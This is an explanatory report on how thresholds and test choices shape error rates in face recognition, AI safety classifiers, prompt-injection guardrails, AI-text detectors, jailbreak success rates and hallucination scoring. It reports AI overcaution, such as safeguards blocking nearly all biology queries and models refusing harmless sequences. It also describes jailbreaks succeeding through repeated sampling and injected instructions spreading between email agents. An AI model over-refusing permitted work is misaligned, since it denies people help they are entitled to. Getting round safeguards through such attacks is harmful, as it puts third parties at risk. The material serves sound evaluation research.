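NIST's face recognition leaderboard uses a false match rate of one in a million, while NIST's login guidelines require one in 10,000. Both rates are reasonable, but a company using the leaderboard to choose login software would be relying on a ranking made at a setting a hundred times stricter than the one it has to meet. The ranking could differ at the company's own setting because, as Grother and colleagues explain, the trade-off curves of two algorithms can cross, so that one is more accurate when false positives must be very rare and the other when they may be more common. The company can check this using the full curves, but neither the curves nor any testing standard can determine how many misses are worth accepting to prevent one false match.

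NIST finds each threshold on its own images, so the same threshold may also not produce the chosen rate at a new site. An owner who copies the threshold may not notice if misses become more common.

One aim of the ISO/IEC standard is to produce the best estimate of field performance, but NIST says its iris evaluation does not assess any specific deployment. NIST's face tests use prototypes from developers' laboratories, which may differ from the products on sale. Grother and colleagues also advise adding to every miss rate the share of images in the owner's database that no software could match, such as those that show no face or are upside down.

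The ranking of products seems to carry over to new kinds of images better than their error rates do. When Grother and colleagues replaced mugshots with poor webcam pictures, misses became two to three times as common. The leading developers stayed mostly the same, though a few others moved up. A NIST ranking is therefore a reasonable basis for a shortlist. To learn what error rate to expect, the owner would have to test the shortlisted products on its own images, with enough known matches to produce 30 misses. If the true miss rate is 1%, that takes about 3,000 mated searches.

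## What does the accuracy of an AI safety classifier depend on?

When a request to an AI model or the model's output scores at or above a safety classifier's threshold, the operator can block the exchange, refer it to a human reviewer or pass the request to a weaker model. The operator chooses the threshold, but most of the harm from errors falls on other people. A false positive denies a useful answer to someone with a harmless request, while a miss can harm people who have never used the system, such as victims of a cyberattack the model helped with.

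The AI company Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in the cybersecurity classifiers. The company deliberately accepts more false positives, setting the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier model. Blocked requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so a false positive gave the user a lower-quality answer instead of no answer.

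Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safety margin so wide that it blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company did this because misuse could be catastrophic and refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The block affected people who wanted help with their lab results until August, when the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it.

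The false positive rate also depends on what the operator wants to catch. After the August update, Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic counts these flags as correct because the classifier is meant to catch "dual-use" work that could be used for either medicine or weapons. A virologist developing a vaccine would count them as false positives.

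### Ten million requests

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. Its safety classifier has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, so it flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 49,995 of the 9,999,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is only 1.9%.

The classifier's accuracy is 99.5%. A classifier that flagged nothing would be 99.99% accurate.

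| Change to the example | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 49,995 | 1.9% |
| One request in 1,000 is harmful | 9,500 | 49,950 | 16% |
| The false positive rate falls to 0.05% | 950 | about 5,000 | 16% |
| A second check confirms 95% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones | about 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |

Whether a precision of 1.9% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If flagged users get an answer from a slightly weaker model, 50,000 worse answers may be acceptable in order to stop 950 dangerous ones. If the operator suspends their accounts, it punishes about 53 innocent people for every guilty one. If staff spend two minutes reading each flagged request, they need about 1,700 hours. Adding the second check in the last row is an easy way to raise precision, but it misses about 50 more harmful requests,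 and it works less well if both checks tend to make the same mistakes.

The operator would also struggle to confirm the 95% figure. Only about one in 200,000 unflagged requests is harmful, so finding the 30 misses that the rule of 30 calls for would mean reading about six million unflagged requests. Testing the classifier on harmful requests written for the purpose is far easier, but these may not resemble the real ones.

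### Reasoning raises accuracy but lowers detection

Many classifiers are language models, which can write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study done at Apple, found that this reasoning usually raised accuracy but lowered the true positive rate when few false positives were allowed.

They studied two tasks. In safety detection, the model judges whether a user's prompt or a chatbot's response is unsafe. In hallucination detection, it judges whether the documents supplied with a question support the answer. There were nine safety tests and six hallucination tests, and eleven models:

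- five standard language models from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families
- three models built to reason (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1)
- three models with extra training for the task (a version of Llama-3-8B for safety, and Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B for hallucination)

Each model judged the cases both with and without reasoning. Its score for each case was the probability it gave the verdict "Unsafe" rather than "Safe", or "FAIL" rather than "PASS". Chegini and colleagues measured accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. They then raised the threshold until the model flagged at most 1% of the harmless cases, and measured the share of targets it still caught.

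| Model and task | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | True positive rate at 1% false positives, with reasoning | The same, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B with extra training, safety | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled), safety | 80.2% | 81.9% | 22.3% | 39.9% |
| Lynx-8B, hallucination | 83.0% | 71.9% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
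| QwQ-32B, hallucination | 85.8% | 81.4% | 39.2% | 51.8% |
| K2-Think, hallucination | 85.7% | 83.1% | 53.3% | 54.4% |

Reasoning generally improved accuracy, but it lowered accuracy on the safety task for DeepSeek-R1 and for Llama-3-8B without extra training. Its effect at a 1% false positive rate was more consistent, with every model's average true positive rate falling on both tasks.

Reasoning raised the accuracy of the safety model in the first row by almost four percentage points. But at the threshold of 0.5, the reasoning version also flagged 15.3% of harmless cases, or about 1.5 million of the 10 million requests above. If the operator allowed false flags on at most 1% of harmless requests, or 100,000, the reasoning version would catch 138 of the 1,000 harmful requests, while the direct version would catch 400.

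Reasoning hurts detection at strict thresholds because it makes the model overconfident. It pushes scores towards 0 or 1, even when the model is wrong. One harmless message began with a 9% probability of being unsafe and reached 99% as the model reasoned. At a threshold of 0.5, a harmless case that scores 0.99 counts as one false positive, the same as one that scores 0.6. But a strict threshold can flag only 1% of harmless cases. If many harmless cases score close to 1, the threshold must be set even higher, and the classifier then misses many unsafe cases. Without reasoning, more of the mistakes had middling scores that a strict threshold could exclude.

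Reasoning can still be the better choice when the threshold allows more false positives. With reasoning, Lynx-8B caught 11 percentage points fewer hallucinations at a false positive rate of 1%, about the same number at 3%, and six points more at 15%. The results also varied by data set. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without it at a false positive rate of 1%. Reasoning produced few confident false alarms on that data set, so the strict threshold reduced detection only slightly.

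As one remedy, Chegini and colleagues averaged the two scores. This worked well for hallucination detection with QwQ-32B, and on CovidQA it caught 79.2% of hallucinations, more than either score alone. With Qwen2.5-32B, however, the average caught fewer unsafe cases (33.0%) than the score without reasoning (36.1%). They also tried telling models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. This helped the reasoning versions, but the versions without reasoning still did better.

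Asking the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 worked less well than reading the probability of its verdict. When QwQ-32B stated its confidence without reasoning, it caught 10.0% of unsafe cases at the 1% limit, against 30.6% with the probabilities. Chegini and colleagues suspect that stated confidence takes too few distinct values. If a model gives hundreds of cases a confidence of 95, no threshold can separate them.

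Some individual results are imprecise. The published percentages for one safety test, XSTest, are consistent with a set of 446 responses, of which 368 were safe, so a 1% limit allows only three false positives. The averages also use a separate threshold for each data set, whereas an operator may have to use one threshold for all its traffic. The agreement among eleven models is therefore better evidence than the figure for any one test.

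### A false positive rate of 50% that was really 1.5%

A published error rate can also be wrong because of how it was calculated. In November 2026, *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) re-analysed DonkeyRail, a public guardrail for AI agents that answer email. DonkeyRail measures how closely an agent's reply resembles the messages the agent has read, since copied text may mean that a malicious instruction is spreading from one agent to another.

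The published results list a false positive rate of 50.0036% for one version of DonkeyRail at a threshold of 0.5. Xiao applied that threshold to the stored cases and counted 23 false positives among 1,500 harmless ones, or 1.5%. The same version caught 1,491 of 1,495 targets.

The original software estimated rates at a threshold of 0.5 by drawing a straight line between the nearest points on the ROC curve, instead of counting the cases. This version of the classifier gives only two scores, one low and one high. A threshold at the high score produces a false positive rate of 1.5%, and a threshold at the low score flags everything. Since 0.5 is about halfway between the two scores, the line gave a false positive rate of about 50%, although no threshold produces that rate. The mistake affected at least one published rate for each of the 21 versions of the classifier.

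The area under the curve gave no hint of a problem. For a version that combines three measures of similarity, it was 0.998 both before and after the correction. (That version's published false positive rate was also nearly right, at 2.2% instead of 1.9%.)

Xiao's three-measure version did far worse on new emails at the same threshold of 0.5. It flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies written by GPT-6 Luna, or 36%. It flagged none of the 48 ordinary acknowledgements but 37 of the 48 replies in which the user had asked for a quotation, so the overall rate depended heavily on how many quotations the test included. It also missed 8 of the 19 replies that passed an unwanted instruction on to later agents. The older test had labelled its targets by whether they contained a fixed phrase, which is easier for a text-matching system to detect than an effect on other agents.

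Even a strict threshold can fail on harmless text that differs from the text used to set it. Xiao raised the threshold until the classifier flagged none of 192 legitimate replies set aside for calibration. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate for replies of that kind should be below about 1.6%. On legitimate replies that used other templates, the rate was 7.8% for GPT-6 Luna and 36% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and the classifier caught only one of the 19 targets. These results come from one artificial email task in which half the legitimate replies involved heavy copying, so they don't predict the rates in a real inbox.

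### Referrals and refusals

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audits a guardrail that can allow a message, block it, or refer it to a human reviewer. If a referral counts as a flag, the guardrail's true positive rate is 94.77% and its false positive rate is 11.70%. If only blocks count, the rates for the same run are 0.80% and 1.51%.

A supplier that quoted the 94.77% and the 1.51% together would be describing a guardrail that doesn't exist. The audit recommends publishing the share of traffic in each of the three outcomes. In its test, 68.5% of traffic went to a reviewer, which it describes as too much for most uses. That share is high partly because the test contained so many attacks. The published rates imply that they made up about 70% of the messages. If attacks were rare, about 10% of traffic would go to a reviewer, which is still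 a million of our 10 million requests.

Refusals cause a similar problem when a general-purpose model does the screening. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked Claude models to judge whether biological sequences were dangerous. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to assess 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Leaving refusals out removes most of the toxins from the calculation, while counting refusals as warnings changes the true positive rate by a factor of about ten. Neither rule is clearly right, since a refusal stops the request but doesn't show that the model recognised the toxin. Claude Sonnet 5 also refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences.

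### What Anthropic's figures show

Biometric evaluators report both error rates at the same setting. Anthropic's announcements about Fable 5's safeguards give a number for one kind of error but only describe the other.

Anthropic trained a new classifier after researchers at Amazon reported a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that it also flags harmless coding requests more often, but doesn't say by how much. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it isn't the true positive rate for harmful requests in general.

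Anthropic reports that its biology update cut biology-related fallbacks, the cases in which a weaker model answers, by about 85%. For harmful and dual-use research content, it says only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger". Fallbacks can drop by 85% because the classifier better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones or because it lets more requests of every kind through. Anthropic says that its classifier became better at distinguishing them. Readers could check this if they had the true positive rates from before and after the update.

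The company also uses different denominators. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early finding that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. If a session contains 20 requests and each has a 0.25% chance of a fallback, just under 5% of sessions will have at least one, so the rate per request could be much lower than the rate per session. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. This is a relative change, so it doesn't show how many interventions remain.

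An average over all users can hide a heavy burden on a few. The 95% figure dates from when Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries, so a biologist might have met a fallback in every session. Another safeguard intervened in some AI development work without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, those few would have had at least 30% of theirs affected. Large organisations send more, so the real share may have been lower. Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers protested.

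The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Fable 5.1, compares false positives without giving rates. The model's cybersecurity safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, despite a wider safety margin, but they are still more likely to trigger than those of another model, Opus 5. The decrease from Fable 5 may be partly because Anthropic now allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so the classifier has less to block.

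The measured false positive rate depends heavily on the choice of harmless text. In an older Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the same classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which has much harder questions. The paper also compares classifiers of different sizes with their robustness held fixed, and finds that larger ones generally have fewer false positives on these questions. Biometric evaluators use the same design, which distinguishes a better classifier from one that simply flags less text.

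Safeguards still block some difficult science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when they interfered with independent tests of Fable 5, the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. These blocks are separate from refusals by the model itself, which Anthropic says are very rare for harmless prompts on sensitive topics.

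### Detectors of AI-written text

Much more threshold data is public for detectors of AI-written text than for safety classifiers. Journals and universities use the detectors to decide whether a person wrote a text, so a false positive can lead to a false accusation of cheating. Several studies in 2026 therefore fixed the false positive rate at 1% or measured it directly.

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 language models rewrite 4,000 abstracts published in one scientific journal between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed. They trained detectors on the rewrites and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

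A detector trained on rewrites by the model it was looking for caught a median of 99.9% of that model's rewrites. A detector trained only on a company's earlier models usually did well too, catching more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 models that had a predecessor. But it caught 99.2% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 4 and only 3.8% of those by the company's next model in the study, Muse-Glimmer. An institution that monitored only its false positives would not have noticed the drop, because the human-written abstracts had not changed.

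Running all 23 detectors together caught nearly all AI-written text, including 98.6% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites, but it also flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts. Each detector alone flagged 1%. If the detectors' errors were independent, the combined false positive rate would be 1 − 0.99^23, or about 21%. It was lower because the detectors often flagged the same abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human-written abstracts, but it missed 33.8% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

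The commercial detector Pangram has a much stricter operating point. In the same study, it wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, a false positive rate of 0.02%. Its miss rate ranged from 6.5% for rewrites by GPT-5 to 79.8% for those by Muse-Glimmer. On a test with equal numbers of human and AI abstracts, its accuracy would be about 97% if the AI abstracts came from GPT-5 and 60% if they came from Muse-Glimmer.

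Nakajima and Mizuno note that the NeurIPS conference screened one track of its 2026 submissions with Pangram and rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the track, without review. At a false positive rate of 0.02%, Pangram would wrongly flag fewer than one of the track's about 970 submissions. But that rate comes from abstracts at least eight years old and may not hold for what people write now.

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, on old and recent abstracts. At a threshold of 0.50, neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9% of the 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Some of the recent abstracts may have been written with AI, so nobody knows how many of the flags were wrong. Changing the threshold made little difference for Pangram, which flagged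 15.8% of the recent abstracts at 0.4 and 14.9% at 0.6.

Pangram's flag rate also varied by subject, from 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts to 26.6% of recent theology abstracts. Karr and colleagues link high scores to long words and academic vocabulary, and warn that detectors treat disciplines unevenly. They may be right, but greater use of AI by recent authors explains the difference at least as well. Neither detector flagged any of the 74 older theology abstracts, and some should have been flagged if theologians' style were enough to trigger a flag.

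Accuracy also depends on what a detector of AI text is meant to detect, because a person can supply the ideas while an AI writes the words, or the reverse. *IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that looks for AI ideas by examining an outline of a text instead of its wording, with a threshold set to flag 1% of a large set of human-written documents. On tests in which one author, human or AI, supplied both ideas and words, it caught 91.1% of the AI documents with a false positive rate of 0.6%. EditLens, an open detector of AI wording with its threshold set the same way, caught 81.8% with a false positive rate of 0.2%. Because EditLens also flagged a smaller share of the human documents, these figures don't establish which detector separates the documents better.

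Rajendhran and colleagues also had people write 50 stories from AI-generated plans. Their detector flagged 68% of the stories, and the newest version of Pangram flagged 8%. On those stories, Pangram is 92% accurate for a university that forbids only AI-written prose and 8% accurate for one that also forbids AI-generated ideas.

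## What choices lie behind attack success, refusal and hallucination rates?

Many safety tests give a language model a list of prompts and count how often it gives a forbidden answer, refuses, or states something false. The result shows no score or threshold, but other choices affect it in the same way a threshold would. The testers decide how many attempts an attacker gets. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, applies some cut-off for what counts as harmful or false. Training mostly fixes the point at which each model declines instead of answering. Each of these can change a published rate by tens of percentage points.

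### One attempt or many

An attack success rate can be the share of adversarial attempts that produce the forbidden result, or the share of targets for which at least one attempt does. These two rates can be very different. Suppose a tester tries each of 100 forbidden requests 100 times, and every attempt independently has a 1% chance of success. About 100 of the 10,000 attempts succeed, so the rate per attempt is about 1%. But the chance that a given request succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. That chance would be about 10% with ten attempts per request and 98% with 392.

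*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published study that reported an 89% success rate for one attack method on Meta's Llama 2 13B model and 31% for a rival method. For each request, the testers sampled 392 responses with the first method and kept the most promising one, but sampled only one response with the second. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one. The first method may still be better, but these two rates can't establish that.

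Repeated tries alone can produce a very high attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from another study and sent each one, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B 50 times, at a setting that makes responses unusually random. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as a success. The original study had reported 31% for the same requests with one response each, and 88% for the best of its 17 attack methods with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is only approximate, but most of the best method's apparent success could have come from the number of tries. Llama 2 is from 2023, so these rates are a poor guide to current models, but extra tries can raise the chance of at least one success for any model whose responses vary.

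Readers can't work out the success rate for many attempts from the single-attempt rate alone. If every request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, 63% will succeed at least once in 100 attempts. If one request in 100 always succeeds and the others never do, the single-attempt rate is also 1%, but the rate after 100 attempts is still 1%. Real models fall between these cases, with some requests succeeding repeatedly and others only by chance. In a further experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 requests under 49 different settings. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% under nearly all of them. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the randomness of the setting, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

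The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attacker. If an operator suspends accounts after three suspicious requests, the success rate within three attempts is informative, at least for attackers with only one account. If anyone can download the model and run it privately, nothing limits the number of attempts. The reported rate also depends on whether the testers attacked the model alone or with the operator's safety classifiers in place, and on whether the figure is an average over types of attack or is for the most successful type.

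### How the judge changes the rate

Reading thousands of responses takes too long for people, so testers usually have a language model judge them. Such a judge is itself a detector, with successful attacks as its targets, so it has its own true and false positive rates. For single attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected result as

observed rate = true positive rate × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate).

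If the judge's error rates differ between two models, equally safe models will get different results. In one example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the observed success rates are 60% and 46%. These numbers imply that the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second. A tester who checked only the judge's accuracy would have missed this difference in error rates.

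Some evidence suggests that such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In another study, measured attack success fell as the tested model's responses got longer. This may be because the model's behaviour changed, or because the judge made different mistakes on long texts.

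False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, independently of one another, the chance that it flags at least one of 50 harmless responses to the same request is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. A tester could therefore report a 92% attack success rate for a model that never produced anything harmful. Some of the 83% for Llama 2 may come from such errors, especially since very random settings produce odd text that judges can misread.

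### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, one can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it for tests judged by language models, and estimating the two error rates from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have also labelled.

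Suppose a judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% reports that 6% of attacks succeeded. The corrected rate is (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 1.2%. In 1,000 attacks, about 12 succeeded and 988 failed, and the judge counted about 11 of the successes and 49 of the failures as successful. About four fifths of the recorded successes are therefore false positives, for the same reason that most alerts are false when a camera scans a crowd with few wanted people in it.

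The correction is undefined when the judge's true and false positive rates are equal, because the denominator is zero and the judge's verdicts carry no information. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes this case. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction is unstable when the two rates are close. If a judge has a true positive rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 25%, a one-percentage-point change in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by 20 points.

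Even a good judge can make the corrected rate unreliable when successes are rare. If the same judge, which catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, had reported 4%, the corrected rate would be −1.2%, which is impossible. Usually this means that chance lowered the number of false positives, or that the 5% estimate was too high for these responses. That estimate is often rough. Suppose it came from a sample of 200 responses that people had labeled harmless, of which the judge flagged ten. The judge's real false positive rate could plausibly be anything from about 3% to 9%, so an observed 6% could reflect a true success rate anywhere from zero to nearly 4%. To estimate the false positive rate to within half a percentage point, people would need to label about 7,300 harmless responses, and the corrected rate would still range from about 0.6% to 1.8%.

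*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction in a large study of scientific peer review, where GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly called three of the other 94 similar, giving a true positive rate of 87.1% and a false positive rate of 3.2%. Because the false positive rate is based on only three errors, the true rate could easily be under 1% or as high as 9%. If GPT-5.4 had called 10% of the pairs in the full study similar, the corrected share would be 8%, with a range of roughly 1% to 11%. To include this uncertainty in its confidence intervals, the study repeatedly resamples the error rates along with the papers.

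Such intervals don't account for the possibility that the judge behaves differently on the new material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* acknowledges that its correction assumes constant error rates across all 65,704 pairs. A safety tester who calibrates a judge on one model's responses and uses it on another's makes the same assumption, and the Claude 2.1 example suggests the assumption can be wrong.

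One alternative is to have people label a random sample of responses from the model under test. The tester starts with the success rate from these human labels, then adjusts it based on the difference between the judge's rate on the full test and its rate on the sample. A version of this method in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* chooses the size of the adjustment to reduce variance. The method requires new human labels for each model, an expense that automated judging was supposed to avoid.

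The formula also covers only single attempts. With 50 attempts per request, it would have to use the rates at which the judge flags at least one of the 50 responses. The judge with a 5% false positive rate does so for 92% of requests with no harmful response and about 99% of those with one. The denominator shrinks to 0.07, and the corrected result would be almost worthless. It would be better to have people check the flagged responses.

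### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. To detect this, testers also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. If the model is treated as a filter, the share of harmful requests it refuses is its true positive rate, and the share of harmless requests it refuses is its false positive rate. Either rate is easy to improve if the other is allowed to get worse.

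Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones, while a second refuses 96% and 2%. The first would look better in a report that covered only harmful requests. Out of 10 million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, the first model answers 10 harmful requests and the second answers 40. But the first also refuses about 3 million harmless requests, compared with about 200,000 for the second. It therefore gives 30 fewer harmful answers and about 2.8 million fewer useful ones. That could be worthwhile if the harmful answers would help someone make a weapon, but it would make no sense if they were rude jokes.

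Developers' published safety scores often count unsafe outputs but not unnecessary refusals. The main metric for disallowed content in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card (the document a developer issues about a model's safety) is "not_unsafe", the share of outputs that do not break the relevant OpenAI policy. A model that refused every request would therefore score 100%. OpenAI built the test from cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. This choice of prompts also affects comparisons between models, because some of the old models' failures will have been bad luck, and a new model that was no better could still score somewhat higher on those prompts.

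Refusal rates can vary just as much in tests that are not about safety. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five coding models name software packages that do not exist. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 1.3% of requests, DeepSeek V3.2 2.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 18.8% and GPT-5.4-mini 31.5%. Each refusal removes a chance to invent a package, so GPT-5.4-mini's refusals lower its invention rate if the tester counts inventions per request, but not if the tester counts them per answer.

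*BioFirewall* reports Claude Opus 4.8's refusal rates for both toxins and harmless sequences. The model refused 76.4% of toxins, nearly 12 times its rate for harmless sequences. The toxin rate alone would not distinguish it from a model that refuses most questions about biology.

This pairing only works if the labels "harmful" and "harmless" are right. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reused were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, but they included one asking for tips on using adult dating apps and another asking how adult websites sell subscriptions. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two clearly did not break it. A model that answered all ten would have an attack success rate of 100% in that category, and a model that refused all ten would have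 the best possible rate, 0%, despite refusing at least two harmless requests. On a different benchmark, those two refusals would count as over-refusal.

### What a wrong answer should cost

Tests of factual knowledge usually count only correct answers. On such tests, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this encourages hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods. Developers choose models partly by these scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

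Their remedy, which first appeared in the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), is to choose a confidence threshold *t* and state it in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being correct can expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. So a model that maximises its score answers when it is more than *t* confident and declines otherwise. At *t* = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3, and at 0.9 it costs 9. (The preprint misprints the middle penalty as 2.)

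Suppose one model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Another model declines 40 of the same questions and gets 52 right and 8 wrong.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | 60 right, 40 wrong | 52 right, 8 wrong, 40 declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 44 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −20 |

The first model is more accurate, but it scores higher only when *t* is below 0.2, where a wrong answer loses less than a quarter of a point. At 0.9, even the cautious model would score higher by declining every question. The models themselves are the same in every row. Like the owner of a face recognition system, whoever sets *t* is deciding how much harm an error does.

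A "hallucination rate" can also have several denominators. For the cautious model, wrong answers are 8% of all questions, 13% of the questions it answered, and 17% of the questions it did not get right. For the model that always answers, the same figures are 40%, 40% and 100%. Live in the Future, a technology site, reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet on a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience, 57%, and a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, calculates that rate as a share of the questions a model did not get right. For GPT-5.5 those were 43% of the test, so it answered at most about 39% of all questions wrongly.

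Two OpenAI models show the trade-off between accuracy and errors on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* reports that o4-mini answers 24% of the questions correctly, gets 75% wrong and declines 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answers 22% correctly, gets 26% wrong and declines 52%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it makes nearly three times as many errors. At *t* = 0.75, o4-mini scores −201 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −56, which is much better but still worse than the 0 a model would get by declining every question.

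Kalai and colleagues also ran SimpleQA on four leading models of 2025. They tested each model as it was and with a consistency check, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers and declines if they disagree. The table gives results per 100 questions when the prompt did not mention the scoring. The wrong and declined columns and the final scores are calculated from the published averages, so they may be off by a few points because of rounding.

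| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | −13 |
| with consistency check | 61 | 9 | 30 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | −83 |
| with consistency check | 42 | 14 | 44 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | −92 |
| with consistency check | 36 | 15 | 49 | −9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | −53 |
| with consistency check | 34 | 20 | 46 | −26 |

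Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest accuracy without the check but the second-highest score, because it declined a third of the questions. The check cut wrong answers by about two thirds for three models and by a third for Claude. But it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check for all four.

Telling the models how a test is scored changes their results too. Without the consistency check, Grok 4's average score per question with a penalty of 1 point per error rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt stated the penalty. But at stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check.

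Kalai and colleagues concede that people seldom tell a chatbot how confident it has to be, so a test that leaves out the scoring rule is closer to ordinary use. Without a stated rule, the model has to apply its own threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found signs of such a threshold in GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. When given no threshold, GPT-4o was less likely to decline a question the more confident it was. Confidence predicted its decisions about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or any other factor studied.

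Training can set this threshold. If developers give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and a fixed penalty of λ points for an error, the model does best by answering whenever its confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ). *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each penalty therefore gives only one operating point. A penalty of 1 trains the model to answer when its confidence exceeds 50%, which may suit a quiz but not a question about drug doses.

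### Models that decline without following the threshold

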